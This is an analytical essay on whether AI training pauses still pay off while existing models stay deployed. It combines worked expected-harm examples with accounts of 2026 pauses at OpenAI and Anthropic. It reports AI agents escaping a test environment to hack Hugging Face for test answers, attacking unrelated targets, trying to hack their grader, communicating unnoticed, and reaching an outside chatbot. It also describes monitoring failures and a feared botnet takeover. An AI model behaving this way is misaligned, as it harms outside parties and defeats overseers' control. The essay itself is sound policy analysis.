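# Does continued deployment erase the benefit of an AI training pause, or only fail to add one?

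## What does a pause on training stop, and what keeps running?

An AI training pause is a halt to training new frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Companies can choose to pause, or governments can require it. Researchers and campaigners have argued over such pauses since 2023, and in 2026 two of the leading developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), stopped or postponed parts of their own training. These pauses usually leave existing models in use, so someone who was using a chatbot to defraud people before a pause can continue during it. Some people conclude from this that a pause backfires, while others conclude only that it doesn't help with that problem. Which conclusion is right depends partly on exactly what the pause stops.

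### From training to users

Developers train a large model in two rounds. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well what comes next. This occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and gives the model most of its general knowledge. In post-training, the developer makes the model usable by training it further on examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's newsletter describes as "a training method that uses feedback to improve how models behave". The model makes many attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Much of a modern model's skill at coding and at long tasks comes from post-training.

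Running a model after training is called inference. Internal deployment is use of the model by the developer's own staff, for instance to write code or run experiments. It usually begins before the model's public release, and sometimes with fewer restraints. After a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that "models are running without guardrails inside AI companies". Public deployment gives customers access to the model, through an app or an interface that lets other companies build it into their software.

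A training-only pause stops pre-training and post-training for anything more capable than the current frontier, but allows internal and public deployment to continue. The boundary is least clear in post-training. Few advocates of a pause would want to forbid a developer from retraining an existing model to refuse dangerous requests more often. But retraining the same model to work unsupervised for much longer may effectively produce a new frontier model.

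The harms at issue are misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with a model, as when a scammer has a chatbot write thousands of emails that pretend to come from the victims' banks. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. In the July incident, an example of misalignment, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, along with four other services, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI did not intend this, and Transformer explained that the models did it because it was a good way to reach the goal they had. The same break-in would have been misuse if a person had used the models to cause it on purpose.

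### What pause proposals leave in place

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the best-known proposal for a pause, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not ask OpenAI to stop selling GPT-4, which was then the company's newest model.

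Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the idea. Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Pause For Thought*, reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend the six-month version, which many participants had signed only as a compromise. The participants roughly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses of models would stay legal, or would be reviewed by a regulator like the one that approves medicines in the United States.

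David Manheim, one of the debaters, made the plainest statement about existing models in *What's in a Pause?* (2023): "Current systems aren't going to be withdrawn." Manheim wrote that any ban would target systems more dangerous than those that already exist. Academic research on current models would continue, as would research into making future systems safer, provided it did not involve building dangerous ones. Manheim presented all this as common ground, but in a later post that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Manheim reported meeting "a non-trivial group" who wanted to return to the state of AI before GPT-4 for safety reasons.

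Manheim's own plan, though, covers more than training. He wanted countries to pass laws that, from 2025, would stop anyone from training *or deploying* a system larger than GPT-4 without review by an international body with the power to refuse. A company with a finished but unreleased model above that size would therefore need permission to release it, which a rule about training alone would not require. For models already available to the public, he proposed other measures, including monitoring how people use large systems and prosecuting misuse under existing laws against fraud, market manipulation and the like. He acknowledged that the review of larger models "isn't helpful for the most obvious immediate risks", and gave that as a reason to adopt it, because governments busy with present harms would otherwise neglect the later and larger ones.

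### The halts of 2026

OpenAI slowed down in several steps, which news reports have grouped differently. The first came in July, immediately after the Hugging Face hack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon reopened a restricted route for executing code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. The stop applied to inference, but stopping inference can also hold up training, because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate the attempts that are scored.

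On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have cyberattack abilities that its safety rules class as critical. The same day Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused Astra's development and might delay its release. The pause was partial, as OpenAI wrote on August 18 that some Astra training and evaluation already met its new security requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting.

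That August 18 post also disclosed two separate halts. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs went ahead. The two-week pause was over by then, and 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, that part of the work had already resumed. OpenAI wrote in its newsletter, "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

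Press reports differ on when OpenAI paused. Bernard Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, written for the Associated Press in September, placed OpenAI's first halt in July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, placed the two-week pause in August. OpenAI's post gives no start date for those two weeks. Most likely, Condon was counting from the stop on research runs right after the hack, and Nolan from the month when OpenAI announced the training pause.

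The September halt was broader. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), reports that on September 20 an OpenAI agent in a closed test environment got through a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot outside. On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and had stopped running them with tools. ChatGPT and the public API continued as normal. The article gives this announcement the title of the August post, which may have added to confusion between the two episodes.

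OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and announced this on October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The halt lasted six days counting from its announcement on September 25, and no more than eleven counting from the incident. For three weeks after training resumed, anyone relying on the September announcement would have thought the halt was still on. Internal use of the most advanced models also resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The training run in which the agent had escaped did not resume; 北京商报 reported that OpenAI had said it would abandon that run and start a new one. It is less clear whether the October restart included the largest planned run, on hold since August, because Reuters reported only that training of the most capable models had resumed.

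Anthropic has delayed training twice. At the start of September it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, as Nolan wrote at the time. The second delay is ongoing. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing that the company had put off pre-training its next model for "at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on LessWrong. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted this delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also gives January as the earliest start, and mentions a separate 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on its successors.

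These cases only loosely fit the idea of a training-only pause. OpenAI's August halt applied to reinforcement learning, a part of post-training. Anthropic's current delay applies to the pre-training of one model. In July and September, OpenAI also restricted internal use, which a training-only pause would not have restricted. Both companies acted voluntarily and for weeks at a time, while other developers were free to continue, so the cases are poor evidence of what a long, binding, industry-wide pause would do. They are better evidence of what happens to public access when a company stops training.

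### What the public could use meanwhile

Public access continued and in some respects grew. In the same newsletter issue that explained the August slowdown, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, announced that advertising in ChatGPT would reach 31 more European markets the following week, and reported more than two million business customers. None of this required a new frontier model, because a company can offer an existing model to more people, or to new kinds of customers, while its training clusters are idle.

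Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Anthropic put off its next pre-training run that month, but the public had newer models to use than in the summer, when both companies first stopped parts of their training.

OpenAI had been training again for more than a month when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so that release did not fall inside a halt. Amodei did not name the day in November on which pre-training would have begun, but counting back six weeks from January 1 gives November 20, so Fable 5.2 may well have come out shortly before the delay took effect. The two releases still show the lag between training and release. Models that reach customers this month finished most of their training some time ago, and a run that a company postpones this month would have produced a model for some later date. OpenAI's chief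 executive, Sam Altman, said in August that he still expected new models soon and that the hold on training would affect later releases, 刘 reported.

A halt to training therefore need not freeze what the public can use. The public frontier can even rise in the first months as developers release models they had already trained, unless the rules also cover release, as Manheim's would have. On September 28, three days after announcing the training halt, OpenAI made a separate decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Thomas Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In 2023 Manheim had worried about the opposite, a voluntary pause used as a smokescreen for continuing everything and releasing it slightly later.

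Manheim's post cited harms from systems that already existed, and a commenter objected that a pause on frontier models would do nothing to reduce them. That objection does not imply that a pause would add to those harms. People who point to continued deployment can mean either the stronger claim, that a training-only pause makes misuse worse than it would have been otherwise, or the weaker claim, that misuse of existing models would be the same with or without the pause.

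## How does making misuse worse differ from leaving it unchanged?

To claim that a pause makes misuse worse is to compare two worlds, one with the pause and one without it. The benefit of a pause is a comparison of the same kind, except that it takes in every sort of harm:

*benefit = expected harm without the pause − expected harm with the pause*

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 3 per cent chance of 1,000 units of damage, for example, counts the same as 30 units of certain damage. The pause does more good than harm if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected harm it adds over the same period, however much harm people still do while it lasts.

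### The world without the pause

The left side of the subtraction is the no-pause baseline, or what would have happened over the same period had training continued. Economists routinely use such baselines to assess regulations. Mercatus Center's *Baselines*, a short guide to the analyses US agencies must carry out for major rules, defines a baseline as "a realistic portrayal of what the world would look like" without the rule, and calls for evidence to support it. A realistic baseline for an AI pause includes plenty of misuse, because people were already misusing the existing models and most would have continued.

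Whether a pause makes misuse worse depends on how much misuse there would have been without it. The year before the pause can be a misleading baseline, even though it is on record and the no-pause world never happened, because misuse can rise during a pause for unrelated reasons. Suppose misuse causes 8 units of harm in the year before a pause and 10 units in each year of it, because more people have started using the existing models. If they would have started anyway, misuse would also have caused 10 units a year without the pause, so the pause has not made it worse. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers while parts of its training were on hold, and it would probably have done so if all its training had continued.

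A world without risk is another bad baseline. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to launch AI far more capable than people, Bostrom (2026) argues that the choice is "between different risky trajectories". In reply to writers who liken building such AI to Russian roulette, he compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He argues that holding back also leads to deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes that advanced AI might one day prevent.

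Bostrom's warning to supporters of a pause applies equally to some of its critics. Someone who objects that fraud and cyberattacks would continue during a pause is comparing it with a world in which these crimes stop, but continuing to train AI would not stop them either.

### Which misuse can a pause prevent?

A single total for harm hides which harms a pause affects. EPA (2024), the United States' environmental regulator, tells its analysts to identify each source of benefits and costs and to present them separately. For a training-only pause it is enough to split the harm into three parts:

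- misuse at existing capability, which is what people do with the models that are available when the pause begins;
- added misuse from successors, which is whatever people would do with more capable models over and above that;
- misalignment.

Added misuse from successors is a kind of marginal risk, a term that AI policy researchers adopted in debates about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined the marginal risk of open models as the misuse they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They reviewed earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk. For instance, a study might show that a chatbot gives dangerous information without checking whether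 a search engine gives it too.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, brought the term "marginal risk" to a wider audience. It recommends that policymakers "center their calculus around the marginal risk", meaning risk beyond the level that society is used to from earlier technologies, and it too gives search engines as the example. Some readers of the draft asked for clearer definitions, including of this term.

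The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose fraudsters would do 50 units of damage a year with search engines and other older tools, 60 if they also had today's chatbots, and 63 with the chatbots' successors. Measured against older technology, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, the successors' marginal risk is 13 units a year. Measured against today's chatbots, it is 3. A training-only pause leaves today's chatbots in use, so it can prevent only the 3. Crediting the pause with all 13 would wrongly include the 10 units of added damage that fraudsters can still do with those chatbots.

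The definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, fits a pause better. It counts the risk that a new model adds "beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies". The report also warns that small increases can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable at the time. This matters because a long pause blocks many releases. If developers would have launched a new model at the start of each half-year, and each launch would have raised misuse by 1.2 units a year, no single launch would look alarming beside the existing 10 units a year of chatbot misuse. Over two years, the four launches would add 6 units. Measuring what the pause prevents therefore requires comparing all four models with those available when it began, rather than each with its predecessor.

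### A two-year pause in numbers

These numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together. Suppose that without a pause, misuse at existing capability causes 10 units of harm a year for two years, misuse of successor models adds 3 units a year, and the expected harm from misalignment is 30 units. Now suppose that a two-year pause leaves misuse at existing capability unchanged, prevents the added misuse from successors, and gives researchers time for safety work that lowers the expected harm from misalignment to 18 units.

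| | Without the pause | With the pause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse at existing capability | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Added misuse from successors | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Misalignment | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| **Total** | **56** | **38** | **18** |

The benefit is 18 units. The weaker claim is true here, because misuse of existing models is the same with or without the pause. That misuse accounts for 20 units, more than half of the harm that remains under the pause, so critics are right to treat it as serious. But the 20 units appear in both totals, so they don't change the difference between them. If misuse caused 200 units of harm instead, the totals would be 236 without the pause and 218 with it, and the benefit would still be 18. The pause would then prevent 8 per cent of all the harm instead of 32, which might be a good reason to put more effort into fighting fraud, but not to think the pause had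 achieved less.

The misalignment row has to include danger that arises after the pause ends. Developers launch the more capable models within the two years if there is no pause and afterwards if there is one, and the 18 units are the danger of that later launch. Counting only the two years of the pause would put misalignment under the pause at zero and the benefit at 36, which would treat postponing a danger as removing it. Misuse can be counted over the two years alone, because the example assumes that later misuse is the same with or without the pause.

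Is it plausible that two years of safety work would cut the danger from 30 to 18? Bostrom's models also assume that the probability of disaster at launch falls as safety work advances, while people stay exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's model of a leading AI lab, puts a figure on each side of this trade-off. Gan treats irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard, a chance of catastrophe per month that adds up over time. Prolonging a pause by a month lowers the total hazard by

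$$v = mA - w$$

Here $A$ is all the hazard still to come, $m$ is roughly the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and $w$ is the hazard from keeping the current model running for that month. At the start of Gan's main scenario, $mA$ is about 0.119 and $w$ is about 0.002, so waiting a month adds about a fiftieth as much hazard as the research removes.

These figures are not measurements. Gan starts from the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, that the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed and 40 per cent under strict regulation. Gan then represents the regulation as a one-year pause and calculates that each month of safety research must remove 8.3 per cent of later hazard for the pause to have that effect. The drop from 30 to 18 needs only 2.1 per cent a month. At Gan's rate, the 30 would fall to about 4, and the benefit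 of the pause would be about 32 units instead of 18. But as Gan writes, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, and the true figure could be close to zero.

Gan's model also differs from the table in that harm from the current model does not cancel out. Gan adds up hazard only until AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything, and assumes the danger ends there. That takes 18 months at full speed, or 30 if development follows the same course after a year's pause, so the pause adds a year of exposure. The table instead assumes that people misuse today's capability for the whole two years whether or not successors arrive, which seems right for most misuse. A fraudster can keep using an old model when a better one comes out, and even if the company retires the old one, the new one can usually write the same emails. Developers cannot recall open models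 at all.

The 20 units may not cancel exactly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that once a dangerous technology exists, it remains a risk even if development stops. Further development can lower that risk by bringing protective technology sooner or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. Successors might, for example, help banks catch fraud that criminals commit with today's models. If that reduced misuse at existing capability from 20 units to 16 in the no-pause world, the pause would forgo 4 units of protection and its benefit would be 14, the same as if it had caused 4 more units of misuse.

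### When is misuse worse, and when is the benefit gone?

Suppose the pause itself causes $x$ extra units of misuse a year, perhaps because developers who cannot train better models work harder at selling the ones they have. Total misuse over two years is then $20 + 2x$ with the pause and 26 without it, and the benefit of the pause is $18 - 2x$.

| Extra misuse a year ($x$) | Total misuse with the pause (26 without) | Benefit of the pause |
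|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 26 | 12 |
| 6 | 32 | 6 |
| 9 | 38 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | −2 |

When $x$ is below 3, the pause reduces total misuse, because it prevents more misuse of successors than it causes with existing models. At 3, total misuse is unchanged. Between 3 and 9, the stronger claim is true, since people do more harm through misuse than they would have without the pause. But the pause still does more good than harm in this range. The benefit is gone only when $x$ is above 9.

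A pause can make misuse worse without erasing its own benefit. In this example, the pause makes misuse worse overall if it raises misuse of existing models by more than 30 per cent, from 10 units a year to over 13. To erase the benefit, it has to nearly double that misuse, to 19. If a pause raised misuse of existing models by half, it would make misuse worse overall but still come out 8 units ahead. It would also raise a question of fairness that the totals leave out, because the victims of the extra fraud would be harmed by a policy that reduced danger to everybody.

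When $x$ is below 3, neither the stronger nor the weaker claim is quite true. If $x$ is 2, for example, misuse of existing models differs from what it would have been without the pause, so the weaker claim fails. But total misuse is lower than it would have been without the pause, so the stronger claim also fails. People can easily misunderstand each other here if one side is considering only existing models and the other is considering the total.

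The general formula shows what keeps the thresholds apart. Let $T$ be the length of the pause in years, $s$ the added misuse from successors per year, and $M_0$ and $M_1$ the expected harm from misalignment without and with the pause. The benefit is then

$$B = T(s - x) + (M_0 - M_1)$$

Total misuse gets worse when $x$ is greater than $s$, but the benefit of the pause disappears only when $x$ is greater than $s + (M_0 - M_1)/T$. Neither threshold depends on misuse at existing capability. The difference between them is the gain on misalignment divided by the length of the pause, which in the example is 12 units over two years, or 6 a year.

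The gap between the thresholds therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks misalignment is, and people disagree widely about that. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent, Gan cites a forecasting group, Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures cover different events and periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but the highest is fifteen times the lowest. If both misalignment figures in the example were cut to a tenth, to 3 units without the pause and 1.8 with it, misuse would still get worse at 3 but the benefit would disappear at 3.6, so the two thresholds would nearly coincide. They would coincide exactly if safety work achieved nothing.

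Two people can agree on every figure for misuse and still disagree about the pause. They can judge whether misuse is worse by comparing levels of the same harm, such as fraud or cyberattacks. But to judge whether the pause's benefit is gone, they must also weigh fraud against the chance of losing control of AI, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. Gan faces a similar problem in weighing catastrophe against the AI services that customers lose to safety measures, and reports the two separately.

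### What if successors would add no misuse?

The weaker claim looks most damaging to the case for a pause if successors would not have added any misuse, which is possible for some kinds of harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judges the added risk of an open model to be minimal if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. A similar argument applies to successors in general. If existing chatbots already write scam emails convincing enough to fool any potential victim, a model that writes better ones adds little.

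The risk of misuse is unlikely to stay unchanged in every case. According to the same framework, better reasoning makes misuse more practical wherever users can still get around a model's safeguards, with the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. OpenAI also judged in August that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, which could make more serious attacks possible.

But if the added misuse is zero, the total without the pause falls from 56 to 50 units, with 20 from misuse and 30 from misalignment. The total with the pause is still 38. Misuse is 20 units either way, so the pause's benefit of 12 units comes entirely from reducing misalignment. Any extra misuse the pause causes would reduce that benefit, and it would take 6 extra units a year to erase it. A training-only pause can therefore be well worth having even if a critic is right that it does nothing to reduce misuse.

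## Which risks is a late pause meant to reduce?

In the two-year example, 12 of the 18 units of benefit came from reducing misalignment. Those figures are only illustrative, but many of the people who called for a slowdown in 2026 also worry mainly about losing control of models more capable than today's. They propose a late pause, which is one that begins when existing models can already do serious harm or are close to it.

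In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes their hope that society will have the option to "buy time to address emerging risks", improve security and strengthen oversight. A month earlier Anthropic had asked for a similar option, so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up with the technology, according to *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), another post on Reece's blog. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges many reasons to control when developers build AI above a given capability level, but focuses on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

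### Why misalignment becomes more dangerous

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that the safe development of advanced AI depends on progress in making it safe, the ability to evaluate its risks, and restraint in making it more capable. A pause is a form of restraint, and it gives safety progress and risk evaluation time to catch up.

Suppose researchers need four months to find and fix the worst faults in a new model. If a new model arrives every six months, they have two months to spare. If AI then takes over much of the work of building its successors, and a new model arrives every two months, researchers are only halfway through checking one model when the next appears. The half-checked model may also have helped to build the new one.

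A more capable model can also do more damage through any fault that researchers miss. Suppose one long task in 10,000 ends with the model doing something destructive. If it can do at most $100,000 of damage, the average cost is at most $10 a task, which a company might accept. If a more capable model fails just as often but can do up to $100 billion of damage, the average cost could reach $10 million a task.

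In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for deciding that the industry must slow down (Amodei, 2026). One was the Hugging Face hack. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

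### What the Hugging Face hack showed

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion that it suspected an AI agent had carried out alone. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models had been taking an internal test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to a test problem, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into machine learning company Hugging Face*.

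OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but only within the test, so the break-in counts as misalignment. Amodei adds that a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them, and that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

It is harder to tell what goals the models had. Training rewards high scores, and stealing the answers produces them. The hack is therefore good evidence that models will use harmful means to reach a goal that people have given them, but much weaker evidence that they have lasting goals of their own, such as gaining power or escaping human control. Still, a capable enough model that would do anything for a test score could be very dangerous, whether or not it had other goals. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that the incident had stirred debate about how far AI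 agents can act on their own.

The hack also doesn't show how often the models that customers use, with their usual safeguards, would do the same. In a statement quoted by ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, OpenAI wrote that the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse requests to help with cyberattacks so that it could measure what they could do. But the incident is relevant to misuse, because a criminal who obtained models this capable, with the refusals removed, could deliberately use them to attack a target.

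Poor supervision also contributed to the hack. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter about AI, reports that OpenAI had trained models for months with access to what was effectively a shared message board, and discovered this only after the hack. Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to treat the hack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This counts against the conclusion that OpenAI needed better monitoring more than the world needed a pause. The months of unnoticed messages also support the argument that methods for checking models are falling behind.

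A training-only pause that began the day before the hack would not have prevented it, because the models already existed and OpenAI was testing them. Amodei is worried about the same behaviour in a more capable swarm. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast is his own judgment, and the hack itself did little economic damage. But if he is even roughly right about the growth in capability, preventing an attack by a more capable swarm would be worth far more than preventing the hack would have been.

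### Slowing down or stopping?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute proposed one, because researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He says that using them to study the alignment of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models about how training goes wrong. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability, alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the risk.

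His argument assumes that a pause is mainly for studying models. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to draft laws or work out how to verify an international agreement, neither of which requires a very capable model.

Amodei is not asking for a pause either. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this, while training and technical progress continue. His plan has three steps: evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits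 are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

Some of Amodei's critics agree that AI development is dangerous but reject his remedy. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after learning that Anthropic would wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Häggström wants the car to stop. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

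Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If he is right on both counts, most of the risk that a pause could reduce comes from systems that developers have not yet built.

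### The other risks

People also hope to reduce risks other than misalignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay that recommends an international slowdown. Besides loss of control, the essay lists governments having too little time to make policy, the concentration of power in a few countries and companies, and massive job losses. The introduction to Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* adds that a slowdown could allow time to improve security around biology laboratories.

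A training-only pause would affect these risks to different degrees:

| Risk | What the pause can hold back | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Faults in more capable successors | Faults in models already running |
| Misuse | What people could do only with successors | What people can do with existing models |
| Concentration of power | The added advantage of owning successors | The lead and income that companies already have |
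| Social disruption | Changes that need more capable AI | Changes that existing models can cause as they spread |

A pause's effect on concentration of power is the most uncertain. If the leading companies would otherwise use successor models to pull further ahead, a pause limits their power. But it could also protect them from a rival that was about to overtake them. In his post on Anthropic's June proposal, Reece called it "pretty convenient" for the company if its competitors paused while it kept taking in billions of dollars in revenue.

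For most of these risks, a pause helps only if people use the time. Better security at biology laboratories, for instance, might help society cope with future models, and it would also protect against misuse of existing ones. That protection would come from the security measures, which laboratories could take without a pause. A training-only pause is not itself a way to reduce fraud committed with existing chatbots.

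### How long to wait once the system exists

In the paper where he compares humanity to a heart patient, Bostrom gives a more precise argument for pausing late. He divides the future into two phases. In the first, developers have not yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI only loosely, but the term usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. In this phase, safety researchers can study earlier systems and develop theories, but they don't know how AGI will be designed. The second phase begins when developers are able to launch AGI and lasts until they do.

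Safety work may go fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers then have the actual system to work with. They can study how it fails, raise its capabilities slowly, and use it to help with their research. Bostrom calls this early progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

In the first of his eight scenarios, AGI is available immediately. Safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years (3.6 months), 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. If $p_0$ is the probability at the start, the probability after the first 1.3 years is

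$$p = p_0 \times 0.30^{0.3} \times 0.75 \approx 0.52\,p_0$$

Waiting has a cost, because people go on dying of causes that a successful AGI might prevent. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, which ignores any preference for benefits that come sooner, waiting is worthwhile as long as

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,m_0 - m_1$$

Here $r$ is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe. A fall of 25 per cent over a year means $r$ is about 0.29. Today's yearly death rate is $m_0$, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40, and $m_1$ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The left side is the risk that safety work removes during the wait. The right side is roughly what people lose by waiting, since they miss the lower death rate that a successful launch would bring.

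This rule gives a threshold for each period, shown here with what happens to a system that starts with a 20 per cent probability of catastrophe:

| Time since AGI became available | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the period | Waiting pays if risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 2% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 8% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% | 32% |
| After that | 2% | still falling | 54% |

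After 1.3 years the risk is 10.5 per cent. It would have to be at least 32 per cent to justify waiting through the slower third period, so launching is the better choice in the model. The risk fell by about 6 percentage points in the first 3.6 months but would fall by little more than 2 over the five years of the third period.

The same thresholds reproduce all the pauses Bostrom reports for this scenario, although he calculated them with a fuller model. At a starting risk of 1 per cent, he finds it best to launch immediately. At 5 per cent the best pause is 3.6 months, at 20 or 50 per cent it is 1.3 years, and at 80 per cent or more it is 6.3 years. The pauses are shorter if AGI is far away and safety work makes steady progress in the meantime. With 20 years to go and risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the best pause in the model is never longer than 3.6 months.

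Bostrom also finds that it can be best to hurry through the first phase. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best course in his model is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years.

These results depend on rates of safety progress that Bostrom chose for illustration, and on counting only the interests of people alive today, which weighs heavily against delay. Someone who also counts future generations would usually accept a longer wait, because those generations would lose everything if humanity went extinct but very little from a few years' delay. A LessWrong reader of Bostrom's paper objected that in his surgery comparison, a utilitarian planner decides when to operate without asking the patient.

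The LessWrong post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of work in which each step depends on the last, so that adding researchers or AI assistants would not speed it up. If so, a pause of a year or two would end with the main problem unsolved.

A further difficulty is that a training-only pause differs from the one Bostrom models, in which the developer has the dangerous system and delays its launch. In a training-only pause, developers don't train the dangerous system, so researchers can study only its predecessors. They might therefore make progress at the rates Bostrom assumes for the first phase, mostly 5 or 10 per cent a year. Two years at those rates would lower the risk by 10 to 19 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in the first two years with the actual system. Amodei's optimism about the extra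 time depends on today's models being similar enough to their successors for the lessons to carry over. The Hugging Face hack suggests that at least some of the relevant faults have already appeared.

### Pausing now or on a condition

AI risk researcher Katja Grace argues for pausing as soon as possible. Her strongest reason is that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes necessary, because models would keep getting more dangerous while governments and companies were trying to stop. It is also hard to tell how dangerous a new model is, so waiting until people are confident would probably mean waiting too long. Grace expects an early pause to make later ones easier rather than use up a limited supply of goodwill, because people would have set up the mechanisms for pausing and seen them work.

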